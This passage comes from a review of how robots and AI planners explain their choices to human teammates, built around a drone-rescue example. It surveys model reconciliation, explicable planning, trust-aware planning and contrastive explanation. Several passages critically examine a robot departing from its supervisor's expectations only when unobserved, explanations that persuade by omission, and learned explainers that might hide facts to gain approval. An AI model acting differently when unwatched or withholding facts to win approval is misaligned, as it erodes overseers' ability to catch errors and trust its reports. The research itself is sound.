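LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, ran the largest of the timing experiments discussed here. They showed 186 online participants videos of a robot fetching a screw for a gearbox kit. In each video, an experimenter caused a different failure by emptying the screw bin, moving it, or putting the parts tray out of reach. Each participant watched three videos and saw each failure and each explanation style once.

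In the baseline style, the robot announced only that it could not complete its task. In the reactive style, it named the failed step after attempting it. For the proactive style, the researchers added monitors that checked the assumptions behind each step, such as whether the tray was within reach. When an assumption was false, the robot explained the problem before attempting the step.

| Measure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
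|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Timing was appropriate (1 to 7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| Participants who preferred it | 7 | 49 | 127 |
| Identified the cause when the tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The proactive style did best on every measure, but timing was not the only difference, because the proactive messages also gave the cause of the problem, while the reactive ones reported only which step had failed. A reactive message with the cause, that the tray was too far away, might have closed much of the gap. The experiment also concerned failures. A robot that warns of a coming failure is admitting a problem, whereas the coordinator is defending a choice that only looks wrong.

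*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) studied ordinary driving decisions, which are closer to the drone case. Thirty-two people rode in a simulated automated car that gave no explanation, explained before acting, explained afterwards, or explained first and let them approve or reject the action. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ.

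However, explaining earlier is not always better. In *Explaining Before or After Acting?*, Stange and Kopp (2021) had a social robot explain undesirable behaviour. They expected an advance explanation to help, but participants found the behaviour less desirable when the explanation came first. In exploratory analyses, these participants felt less uncertain about what would happen next, but they also felt less in control and trusted the robot less. A warning that leaves no chance to object may give people longer to dislike what is coming. This is a guess, but it fits Gervasio and colleagues' reason for explaining early, that the user can still change the plan.

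Some explanations can wait or be left out. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. They compared a policy of announcing every event immediately with a selective policy, under which the car spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Passengers found the selective policy more appropriate and much less interrupting, but their trust did not differ between the two. The researchers had fixed the timing choices in advance, so the study did not test whether software could make them.

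In the drone example, the coordinator should probably launch B and explain at the same time. Waiting for the leader to read the message would use up part of the two minutes that sending B saves, and the leader can still recall B or send A as well. If the action were dropping the team's only life raft, the coordinator would have to explain early enough for the leader to stop it.

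## Finding the facts the human is missing

Suppose the coordinator is about to launch drone B and has to explain why to the leader. It could mention the headwind, the mast and the smoke, or only some of them. The headwind and the mast are reasons to send B, but the smoke is a reason to send A, so the facts the coordinator mentions affect what the leader concludes.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this selection into a search problem that software can solve. Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by telling the person the facts that make it the best plan in their own mental model. Earlier planners mostly justified a plan in terms of their own model of the task, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a soliloquy. That suits an engineer who is debugging the planner, but a leader with different beliefs could follow the coordinator's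 reasoning and still think that A should have gone.

### The two models

In this method, a model is a formal description of a planning problem's starting situation, its goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. The software uses the system's own model, *R*, and its estimate of what the person believes, *H*. It breaks each model into a list of single statements and compares the lists. For the drones, the lists differ in three places, one for each fact the leader is missing.

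An update changes one statement in *H* to match *R*. An explanation is a set of updates, *E*, and *H* + *E* is the model the person should hold after hearing it. Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, which here means the minutes until a drone reaches the casualty. An explanation of π is complete if, for every alternative plan π′,

*C*(π, *H* + *E*) ≤ *C*(π′, *H* + *E*).

In other words, a person who accepted the updates could find no better plan.

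Every update must agree with *R*, so the coordinator can't invent a storm to persuade the human. The explanation is therefore only as accurate as *R*, which may be wrong.

Showing that the plan would work isn't enough. Suppose the leader also believed that B had a flat battery. Correcting that belief would make B's flight possible in the leader's model, but A would still look two minutes faster.

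### One fact, two facts or three

With three missing facts, the coordinator has eight possible explanations, including silence.

| Facts the leader learns | Time for A | Time for B | Drone that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 min | 5 min | A |
| Headwind | 6 min | 5 min | B |
| Mast | 6 min | 5 min | B |
| Smoke | 3 min | 7 min | A |
| Headwind and mast | 9 min | 5 min | B |
| Headwind and smoke | 6 min | 7 min | A |
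| Mast and smoke | 6 min | 7 min | A |
| All three | 9 min | 7 min | B |

A minimal explanation is the shortest complete one. Here it contains one fact, the headwind. The mast would be an equally good explanation, because the method treats all updates as equal unless a designer weights them differently. A designer might prefer the mast if the leader can confirm it on a map.

The one-fact explanation can cause trouble later. Suppose the leader hears about the headwind, agrees that B should go, and then notices smoke on B's camera. The leader now believes that A needs 6 minutes and B needs 7, and may recall B. The coordinator made the right choice and said nothing false, but it now looks incompetent.

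A monotonic explanation avoids this because it stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about afterwards. A leader told about the headwind and the mast would put A at 9 minutes and B at 5, or 7 after learning about the smoke, so B looks best either way. No single fact has this property, so the shortest monotonic explanation has two facts, while full disclosure has three. For a leader who is likely to see the smoke, the second fact seems well worth the extra second of reading.

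The one-fact explanation is also slightly dishonest, since it works only while the leader is unaware of the smoke. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an explanation short by taking advantage of what a person doesn't know could count as lying by omission. The two-fact explanation also leaves out the smoke, but a leader who learns of the smoke will still agree with the decision.

A simpler rule is to report only the differences that concern the actions in the chosen plan, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan patch explanation, but it would backfire here. The plan is to fly B, and the only difference that concerns B's flight is the smoke. The leader would learn that B needs 7 minutes instead of 5, and would be even surer that the coordinator should have sent A.

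In the drone example, the one-fact explanation is part of the two-fact explanation, but this is not always so. The 2017 paper's example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this sees Fetch tuck its arm before carrying a block across the room, and thinks the tuck is a waste of time. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate lowering step, and the plan will look wrong again. The shortest monotonic explanation consists of two other facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

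### How the search works

To find a minimal explanation, the software starts from *H* and works towards *R*. It first checks whether the plan is already best in *H*. If not, it tries each update alone, then every pair, and so on, and stops at the first model in which the plan is best. To save time, it tries updates that concern the chosen plan or the plan the person expects before the others. For the drones, it stops as soon as it tries the headwind or the mast.

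To find a monotonic explanation, the software starts from *R* and searches for the largest set of facts it can remove such that the plan stays best no matter which of them the person learns. Removing the smoke is safe. Removing the headwind fails because A looks best when only the mast and smoke remain. Removing the mast also fails. Once a removal fails, the software can skip every larger removal that includes it, so if it tests the single removals first, it needs to check only four of the eight models. The smoke is the only fact it can safely leave out, so the explanation consists of the headwind and the mast.

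Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on four standard planning problems in each of three domains. They created the person's model by deleting random parts of the action descriptions.

| Domain | Differences between the models | Minimal explanation | Monotonic explanation | Time for minimal | Time for monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2 to 3 updates | 3 to 5 updates | 12 to 127 s | 305 to 1,101 s |
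| Planetary rover | 10 | 1 to 2 updates | 1 to 2 updates | 13 to 105 s | 2,018 to 3,801 s |
| Logistics | 5 | 4 to 5 updates | 4 to 5 updates | 71 to 100 s | 9 to 14 s |

In the first two domains, most of the differences did not matter to the plan, and leaving them out made the explanation much shorter. In logistics, nearly all of them mattered, so the explanation could not be shortened much.

The search times are a problem for a team that acts in seconds. In one block-stacking problem, finding a minimal explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. Computers have improved since 2017, but the number of combinations still doubles with each extra difference. A coordinator could check every combination almost instantly when comparing a few drones, but probably not when planning a whole day's deliveries.

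Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a faster test that doesn't compute the best plan. It checks, among other things, whether the updates improve the chosen plan or make the expected plan impossible. In two of the four logistics problems, it returned three updates where a complete explanation needed five. It would also fail on the drones, because none of the three facts makes B faster or stops A from flying. The headwind and the mast only make A slower, which the test doesn't check for.

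### Testing the explanations on people

A follow-up paper with the same main title, subtitled *An Empirical Study*, reports two experiments. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues released a first version in 2018 and published it in 2019. Both experiments used maps of a building after a disaster. Rubble had blocked some corridors, so the robot's map differed from its commander's.

In the first experiment, students played the robot. Each saw 12 plans, the true map, and the commander's outdated map, and marked corrections on the commander's map to show that each plan was correct and the best available. The 12 students who got no further instructions mostly marked every difference. The researchers asked another 10 to use as little information as possible, and these students mostly produced minimal explanations. So people can find minimal explanations when asked, but they don't seem to prefer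 them. Marking every difference was easy, though, because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

The students agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes. Some compared the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives. Others left out facts that the commander could work out by watching the robot succeed, such as that a corridor is clear after the robot has driven through it. Omitting these facts would shorten explanations given after the action, but it would not help with the drones, since seeing B arrive does not reveal how long A would have taken.

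In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw a plan and judged whether it was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. Asking for an explanation lost them 5 points, and skipping the map lost them none. They also believed they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible. A good score could double their $10 payment.

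A large majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. This was true even when the explanation showed only that the plan would work, so people did not take every explanation as proof that the plan was best. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

The requests for explanations fit the theory less well. Participants didn't ask for an explanation in about 40% of the cases where another plan looked better on their own map, and they did ask in about a third of the cases where the plan was already the best on their map. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) add that participants seemed to fall into two groups, one that asked often and one that took more risks. Their 2018 version counts 382 cases in which the plan needed explaining, but 27 people judging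 12 maps could make only 324 judgements, so the percentages may be unreliable.

These results are good evidence that people can use the right facts to judge a plan. The researchers supplied both maps, so the study did not test whether software can work out which facts a person lacks. The robot's map was also always correct, so the study cannot show whether participants would have noticed that a plan was bad if its explanation was persuasive.

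### When the leader's beliefs are unknown

In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) note that the original method assumes the system's model is correct, the system has an approximation of the person's model, and neither model contains uncertainty. They allow for uncertainty about the person's beliefs by attaching weights to the beliefs the person might hold. Their software then looks for an explanation that makes the conclusion more probable for the person and is less likely to conflict with what the person already believes. They tested it on benchmark problems, not on people.

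Sreedharan and colleagues describe a stricter approach called a conformant explanation. The software lists every model the person might hold and looks for one set of updates that works for all of them. Four uncertain statements give 16 possible models. The software doesn't have to test each one, because it is enough for the plan to be the best in the most permissive model and to work in the most restrictive one. That shortcut covers uncertainty about what actions require and do, but not about their costs, so it would not apply directly to flight times.

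The drone example has a simpler solution. The coordinator can tell the leader about both the headwind and the mast, without knowing which of the three facts the leader is missing. The headwind alone is not a complete explanation if the leader already knows about the smoke. The two facts together work for a leader who knows any combination of the three, because a monotonic explanation still holds when the person learns extra facts, whether before or after hearing it. The explanation would still fail if the leader had a false belief that the coordinator had not considered, such as that B has a faulty motor.

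The software can also give a conditional explanation, in which it asks the person a question and chooses its updates based on the answer. The coordinator might ask whether the leader knows about the smoke and, if the answer is no, mention only the headwind. But reading and answering a question probably takes longer than reading about the mast. Questions are more useful when one answer can make a long list of facts unnecessary.

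Another option is to track what the person has seen. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg et al., 2026) simulates a person who comes home to find most of the household's objects moved. A robot follows the person for about a minute. It estimates which objects were in the person's field of view, including along their likely route when the robot couldn't see them, and keeps a separate map of where the person thinks everything is. The robot then finds the objects that the person would look for in the wrong place, and a language model picks out those relevant to an activity such as cooking. The system also ran on a real robot.

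A drone team could do something similar with a record of what the leader's display showed and when. But the leader may not notice what the display shows, as Woods and Sarter found with aircrews. Relevance is also a weaker test than reconciliation, because the smoke is relevant to a rescue, yet mentioning only the smoke would lead the leader to the wrong conclusion.

A conversation gives more direct evidence of what someone believes. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, analysed data from 184 people who argued with a program about whether an imaginary venue suited a company event. In each round, participants rated their confidence in the program's argument, chose a counterargument and ranked four views of the venue. Their method keeps a probability for each set of beliefs a person might hold. If someone is 90% confident in an argument, the sets that agree with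 it receive 90% of the total probability. It also learns how each person's stated confidence relates to probability.

The method predicted participants' next rankings better than two earlier methods in every round tested. It also beat a simpler version without the personal adjustment in rounds two to four, but not clearly in round five. It was no better than the simpler version at estimating beliefs about individual arguments. Several rounds of debate would be far too slow during a launch, though a team might have time for them in training.

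### Choosing the level of detail

Which explanation is shortest depends on how the designers divided the world into facts. If the coordinator stores the headwind as six readings along A's route, the headwind might count as six updates and the mast as one, so the software would always choose the mast. Designers could also store each drone's total flight time as one fact. "A will take 9 minutes" would then be a monotonic, one-fact explanation, but the leader couldn't check it or learn from it why A is slow.

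Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the person holds a simplified version of the system's model. When the person proposes an alternative plan, the software restores the fewest details needed to show why it fails. In its basic form, this method can show that an alternative is impossible, but not that it is merely worse. If the casualty needed help within 8 minutes and the leader proposed A, the software would have to restore both the headwind and the mast to show that A would be late.

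This also reduces the work for the leader, who doesn't have to think about wind speeds at ten altitudes to see that A is too slow. However, the method assumes that the leader's model is missing details but contains no false ones. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting people with false beliefs ask about the particular steps they think won't work.

### People who do not look for the best plan

Model reconciliation assumes the person is a perfect planner who will accept a plan if no other plan is better. The 2019 participants evidently weren't perfect planners. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this and say researchers are still far from an accurate model of how people reason with limited time and computing power. One reply is to show only that the plan beats the alternatives the person has in mind, instead of every possible alternative.

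People may also want the chosen plan to win by a clear margin. After hearing about the headwind, the leader thinks B is ahead by only one minute, and might reasonably distrust such a small difference. Designers could require the chosen plan to win by at least two minutes in the updated model. The one-fact explanation would then be insufficient, but the two-fact explanation would still pass, with a margin of four minutes.

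Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the assumption. Researchers show people various messages, ask which steps of a plan then make sense, and train a program to predict the answers. The search then looks for the smallest set of messages after which the program predicts that every step will make sense. This needs no explicit model of the person's beliefs, but it does need data from people similar to the eventual user. The method also selects messages for approval, so a system trained on rescue leaders' judgements might learn never to mention smoke on the chosen route.

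Some disagreements are about goals rather than facts. If the leader wants to keep B for a second casualty, a list of obstacles on A's route should not settle the disagreement. The formal method treats goals like any other part of the model, so it could produce an update that replaces the leader's goal with the coordinator's. In Gillespie's design the leader sets the goals, so the coordinator should change instead.

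### Language models and corrections in both directions

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm that uses a language model to find where the user's model differs from the robot's. The user might ask why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup. The language model matches the request against the robot's records, then checks in a fixed order whether the robot knows this kind of object, whether the action is in fact available, whether the robot has located the object, and whether an unmet condition is blocking the action. If it finds no such condition, it tells the user that the robot was not trained to perform the action. The robot needs no prior model of the user because the system infers the user's beliefs from the question.

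Besch and colleagues tested parts of the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. The explanations were correct in 100% of the cases where the robot had not located the object, and in 79% of those where a condition was unmet. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's records, such as a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a dictionary of these names raised the 79% to 92%. A model that saw the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on every test. The researchers have not yet run a user study. They also leave explanations of why one plan is better than another to future work, so the system could not yet explain why B went instead of A.

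Designers can limit the damage from a language model's mistakes by checking its suggestions with ordinary search. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023), a language model ranks likely repairs to a planning model, and a search accepts only those that meet the formal requirement. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), language models translate the user's questions into formal language, and specialised algorithms do the planning. For the drones, a language model could suggest that the leader doesn't know about the mast, and a short calculation could confirm that the proposed message makes B the better choice.

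The wheelchair system also lets the user correct the robot. If the robot cannot open a drawer because it has recorded the drawer as already open, the user can answer, "But the drawer is actually closed!" The robot then updates its records and offers the action again. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general version in which neither side starts with a complete model. When the person interrupts or does something the robot did not expect, a language model works out which side is missing which fact. In the proposed experiment, a person and a robot organise a dinner party, each with correct but incomplete information, which would test how well they share knowledge but not what happens when one of them is wrong.

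In a drone team, the leader and the coordinator each need to be able to correct the other. Suppose the air is still, but a broken wind sensor reports a headwind for A. A would arrive in 6 minutes and B in 7, so the coordinator should send A. Instead it sends B and explains that A faces a headwind and a mast. This explanation is complete and monotonic according to the coordinator's model, and it would persuade the leader to accept the wrong drone. A leader who can see a limp windsock should be able to say so and have the coordinator plan again.

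The leader can be wrong too. The coordinator could accept the leader's word about the wind straight away, because wrongly deleting a headwind only wastes a few minutes. Wrongly deleting a mast could destroy a drone, so the coordinator could keep the mast on its map until a camera or a second person confirms that it has gone.

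## Choosing between the expected action and an explained departure

The coordinator could avoid explaining its choice at launch by sending drone A, which the leader expects. But help would take 9 minutes to reach the casualty instead of 7.

In explicable planning, software accepts a worse plan because people expect it. It looks for a plan the machine can carry out that is as close as possible to the one the person has in mind. Designers can measure closeness by scoring both plans in the person's own model, where sending B looks two minutes worse than sending A. They can also count the steps that differ or, as Sreedharan and colleagues suggest, have software learn a measure.

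When the expected plan is impossible, even the closest workable plan needs some explanation. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a robot whose commander expects it to take a corridor that rubble now blocks. The robot's best route uses a passage that opened when walls collapsed, and justifying it takes three corrections to the commander's map. The robot could instead clear some other rubble and take a less efficient route that needs only one correction.

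The expected plan can also be dangerous. If the leader doesn't know about the mast, the route they expect A to fly leads straight into it. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, in *Safe Explicable Planning*, warn that software designed to match expectations may behave unsafely, and they add a safety limit. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, extend the idea to machines that learn, which also face this risk while they are learning. In the drone team, the authority check could provide the safety limit.

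### Weighing facts against minutes

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati combine explicable planning with model reconciliation in an algorithm called MEGA. It chooses the plan and its explanation together. In the notation of the previous section, MEGA looks for the plan π and set of updates *E* with the lowest value of

|*E*| + α × [*C*(π, *R*) − *C*\*(*R*)].

Here |*E*| is the number of updates and *C*\*(*R*) is the cost of the best plan in the system's model, so the bracket is the performance lost by using the chosen plan. The weight α sets how much each unit of lost performance counts relative to one update. The plan must work in *R* and be the best plan in *H* + *E*, the person's model after the explanation.

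| Option | Facts to explain | Minutes lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send A | 0 | 2 | 2α |
| Send B, mention the headwind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Send B, mention the headwind and the mast | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Sending B without an explanation is not an option, because A would still look better to the leader. Sending B with the one-fact explanation is the better choice when 2α > 1, or α > 0.5. With the two-fact monotonic explanation, which still holds if the leader later notices the smoke, sending B is the better choice when α > 1.

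In this example, α is the number of facts that the designer would ask the leader to read to save one minute. A designer who sets α below 0.5 would rather make the casualty wait two more minutes than ask the leader to read about the headwind. That is hard to defend in an urgent rescue, though it might be reasonable if the drone were carrying spare batteries.

The score also overrates A, because it measures only whether the choice looks right at launch. The leader will then see A swerve around a mast that isn't on their map and arrive in 9 minutes instead of 3. If the coordinator explains the swerve by mentioning the mast, the leader will estimate 6 minutes for A and 5 for B, and will ask why B didn't go. Sending A has no monotonic explanation, because a leader who learns all three facts will prefer B. A designer who requires every choice to still look right as the leader learns more would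 therefore send B whatever the value of α.

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) describes a related approach that puts explanations into the plan as actions. These can be messages or physical actions that also inform the person. For example, the coordinator might turn a camera towards the mast. The approach also favours plans that match expectations where possible.

MEGA needs to search only once per problem, because α affects how it ranks the candidates but not which ones it finds. A coordinator could therefore keep the candidates and rank them again when the leader gets busier. The search can be slow. On six test problems, an approximate version took 1 to 45 seconds when the two models had two differences, and 53 seconds to 93 minutes when they had ten. Because the software searches while planning, a slow search might delay the launch to the casualty, but it doesn't delay the explanation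 when someone asks for one.

### How people responded to the compromise

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati tested this trade-off in the rescue-map game described earlier, in which participants could give up points for an explanation. On six of the 12 maps, the robot took its best route. On the others, participants might see an explicable plan, the best route on their own map, or a balanced plan, a compromise that came with a shorter explanation.

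| Type of plan | Average updates needed | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | none | 16 |

Moving from the explicable plan to the balanced one takes one update and lowers plan cost by 7.5 units. Moving from there to the robot's best plan takes another 1.5 updates and lowers it by only 3. If these averages described a single problem, MEGA would choose the explicable plan when α was below about 0.13, the balanced plan between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's best plan above 0.5. The averages come from different sets of maps, so these thresholds are rough.

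Participants asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable, as the theory predicts. They asked about balanced plans roughly as often as about the robot's best plans, because both looked worse than the route they expected. A balanced plan therefore shortens the explanation but doesn't make surprise less likely. If the coordinator will surprise the leader anyway, it may as well consider the best plan. But the evidence is weak, because this comparison used only two maps, with 13 responses to explicable plans and 12 to balanced ones.

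Participants also sometimes asked about explicable plans, probably because checking a route takes effort and the game's penalties encouraged caution. The score counts an expected plan as no effort for the leader, even if the leader has to study it.

### Setting the weight

MEGA lets the designer choose α. The choice should depend on how much a lost minute matters and how much of a burden it is to convey a fact. Urgency raises α because each minute matters more, while a heavy workload lowers it because each fact takes attention from something else. The following table uses invented numbers and the one-fact explanation.

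| Situation | Cost of a lost minute | Cost of a fact | α | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly injured casualty, leader free | 10 | 1 | 10 | B, explained |
| Badly injured casualty, leader handling two emergencies | 10 | 5 | 2 | B, explained |
| Delivering blankets, leader free | 1 | 1 | 1 | B, explained |
| Delivering blankets, leader handling two emergencies | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | A |

Poor communications can also make facts harder to convey. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati cite a robot in a collapsed building and a rover on Mars, which may have little bandwidth. They also suggest a lower weight for a robot that has just received a software update. It could reveal its new abilities a few at a time and otherwise work as before, to avoid alarming its users.

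People also differ in how readily they ask for explanations, so one value of α is unlikely to suit everyone. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, an earlier version of the work, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) propose that software learn α from its interactions with each person. This seems sensible for the weight given to each fact in an explanation. But the weight given to each minute depends on a judgement about the casualty, so the leader should probably set it along with the team's priorities.

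Current trust is harder to represent with a single weight. A leader who distrusts the coordinator may want to check the wind before believing what the coordinator says about it, so each fact takes more effort and α is lower. A leader who trusts the coordinator may let B go without any explanation, which MEGA's score doesn't account for.

### Acting as expected until trust is high

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) models a robot whose supervisor can either watch it, and stop it if needed, or do something else. The supervisor watches less often as trust rises. For each task, the robot can follow either a plan that makes sense to the supervisor, because the supervisor expected it or the robot explained it, or its own best plan without explanation.

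In their model, a plan that makes complete sense to the supervisor raises trust by one level. An unexplained departure also raises trust if the supervisor isn't watching, because they see only that the robot reached its goal. If the supervisor is watching, trust stays the same or falls, and they may stop the robot partway. The software works out which kind of plan costs least over many tasks at each level of trust. With four levels, the usual answer was for the robot to act as expected at the two lower levels and follow its best plan at the two higher ones.

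Zahedi and colleagues tested this policy with 79 people, mostly students, over ten rounds each. In every round, a participant could monitor the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. The robot's map differed from the participants' map, so its best plan usually looked impossible to them.

| Robot's policy | Trust after the last round (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 0.74 |
| Expected or best plan at random | 0.55 |
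| Always its best plan | 0.39 |

Trust grew about as much under the trust-aware policy as when the robot always acted as expected, and the difference was not statistically significant. The average total cost was 156 under the trust-aware policy and 3,170 when the robot always acted as expected.

That twentyfold saving depends heavily on one task. In three of the four tasks, the expected plan cost the robot between 8 and 17 units, and its best plan cost 6 to 8. In the task reserved for the highest level of trust, the expected plan cost 500 and the best plan 19. Participants who came to trust the always-expected robot were then given this task, so their costs were very high. Insisting on expected behaviour can therefore raise costs greatly, but a typical team might save much less by allowing departures. The researchers also excluded people who had monitored three rounds or fewer, who may have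 been the most trusting.

The study still gives a useful estimate of how often people watch. Outside the trust-aware group, participants monitored about 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust and 23% at the highest. Suppose a leader sees B take off without explanation, recalls it after a minute and sends A, which reaches the casualty 10 minutes after B launched. If the leader hadn't been watching, B would have arrived in 7 minutes.

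| Level of trust | Chance that the leader is watching | Expected arrival, B unexplained | Time saved by explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 72% | 9.2 min | 2.2 min |
| Second | 64% | 8.9 min | 1.9 min |
| Third | 52% | 8.6 min | 1.6 min |
| Highest | 23% | 7.7 min | 0.7 min |

Sending A takes 9 minutes, so sending B without an explanation is faster at every level of trust except the lowest. But if the leader always accepts the explanation, sending B with one takes 7 minutes, which is faster than either alternative. Even at the highest level of trust, the explanation saves 42 seconds on average, which is probably longer than it takes to read one fact.

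A policy that takes unexpected actions only when nobody is watching is uncomfortable, because the leader may have to answer for actions they never saw and so, in Gillespie's terms, haven't accepted as reasonable. The model also assumes that the robot is right about the task. If the coordinator is sending B because of a broken wind sensor, high trust means that the person most likely to notice isn't watching. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and suggest giving the robot some doubt about its own model and a large penalty for failing unobserved, so that it doesn't build up more trust than it deserves. A simpler precaution would be to record the explanation even when the coordinator doesn't interrupt anyone with it.

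Both MEGA and the trust-aware model treat a plan that people expected all along as equivalent to one that made sense only after an explanation. This leaves open whether people care about the difference. The experiment can't answer this, because its robot never explained anything. If an explained surprise builds less trust than an expected action, both methods will recommend too many surprises.

### The case for prediction over explanation

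In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Wood (2024) doubts that explanations are what the people who rely on a machine need most. Wood accepts that explanations help engineers design a system and find its faults, but argues that safe use in the field depends on a handler who has trained with that particular machine and can predict what it will do.

The main analogy is a combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect the dog's reasons, but its handler knows when it will behave, when it may not, and when it will misbehave in a predictable way. An animal psychologist might explain dogs' behavior better than the handler and still be worse at predicting what this dog will do. Wood also describes a pet dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. One means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and must be leashed at once. Telling a stranger that this sniffing is "faster and more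 frantic" doesn't help much, because the stranger doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs.

Wood also raises practical objections. If a weapon operates with no human oversight, nobody is there to read its explanation. If someone is overseeing it, an explanation short enough to read in time may leave out the factor that matters. Some explanations are also worthless. In an example Wood takes from computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, an image classifier highlighted nearly the same parts of a picture as evidence for a Siberian husky and for a transverse flute. Wood's greatest worry is that commanders will treat explainability as a checklist item and give machines to people with only general training because the machines provide explanations.

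Wood cites Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with an advanced combat system, mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood attributes the shootdown to poor teamwork between people and machines and between units, and argues that better communication would have prevented it. Explaining the system's internal workings would not have addressed that failure.

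The obvious objection is that practice can't prepare a handler for situations nobody has met before. Wood quotes Arthur Holland Michel, writing for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research about a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Its operators can't know what it will find, so they can't know exactly what it will do. Wood answers that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and that what matters is whether we can predict the drone's behaviour given what it encounters.

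This answer works only if the handler knows what the machine has encountered. A leader who has worked with the coordinator for a year may know that it sends whichever drone will arrive sooner. They will still expect A, because they don't know about the headwind or the mast. A dog handler is usually close enough to see much of what the dog is reacting to, whereas the team leader may be miles from the drones. Wood also concedes that a well-tested system can still act "in wholly unpredictable ways", and sets aside systems that go on learning after deployment, whose behaviour a handler would have to keep relearning.

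Much of Wood's criticism concerns explanations of a machine's internal reasoning, but "A has a headwind" is a claim about the world, which the leader may be able to check without knowing anything about the software. The claim can still mislead if the wind sensor is broken. The practised leader has an advantage in that case, because they may have seen the coordinator favour B on calm days.

Wood offers no experiment comparing practised teams with well-explained ones, so the argument rests on the analogy and the cases. It seems strongest for a stable machine that one person uses repeatedly, especially when that person has only seconds to intervene. It is weaker for a team whose members and tasks keep changing, or whose leader can't see what the machines detect. A rescue team will often need both practice and explanations. Practice also allows shorter explanations, because an experienced leader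 who sees B take off may already suspect that something is slowing A and may only need to be told what it is.

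## Answering why this action or team member was chosen over another

A leader who sees drone B take off usually wants to know why B is going instead of A, rather than a general account of the launch. This is a contrastive question, which asks why one thing, the fact, happened instead of another, the foil. The foil is the alternative the questioner had in mind, and people often leave it unsaid.

A contrastive explanation covers only the differences between the chosen option and the alternative the person asked about, called the foil. Suppose a leader asks why one drone was launched rather than another. Both drones could help the casualty and both have charged batteries, so neither fact answers the question. The same launch would need a different explanation if the leader asked about a different foil.

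| Question | What separates the fact from the foil |
|---|---|
| Why B instead of A? | A has a headwind and a mast in its way |
| Why B's usual route instead of the helicopter approach? | The coordinator has no authority to use the approach |
| Why launch B now instead of in ten minutes? | The casualty is badly injured |

Explaining why the team chose B over A requires less than a complete explanation in model reconciliation, which must show that B beats every alternative. Suppose the team had a third drone, C, which is 12 minutes away but which the leader believes could arrive in 4. Telling the leader about the headwind and the mast answers the question about A. But the leader now thinks A would take 9 minutes, B 5 and C 4, and will ask about C next. The shorter answer is enough if the leader has only one alternative in mind, but a leader considering several may need more than one answer.

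### Goals, beliefs and preferences

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how software can work out such answers. BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, and Wang and colleagues used this kind of software for their household robot.

The method uses a goal-plan tree, in which the main goal at the top branches into smaller goals and finally into actions. At some branching points the agent must do everything below, and at others it chooses one option. An option can have a condition, such as having money.

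In the paper's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen's coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has decent coffee in her office, but the agent can only get it when she is there. The shop's coffee is good but expensive.

Winikoff explains an action with three kinds of reason that people also use to explain their own choices, according to earlier research. A desire is a goal that the action serves. A belief is a condition that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative. A valuing is a preference for the chosen option over another available one.

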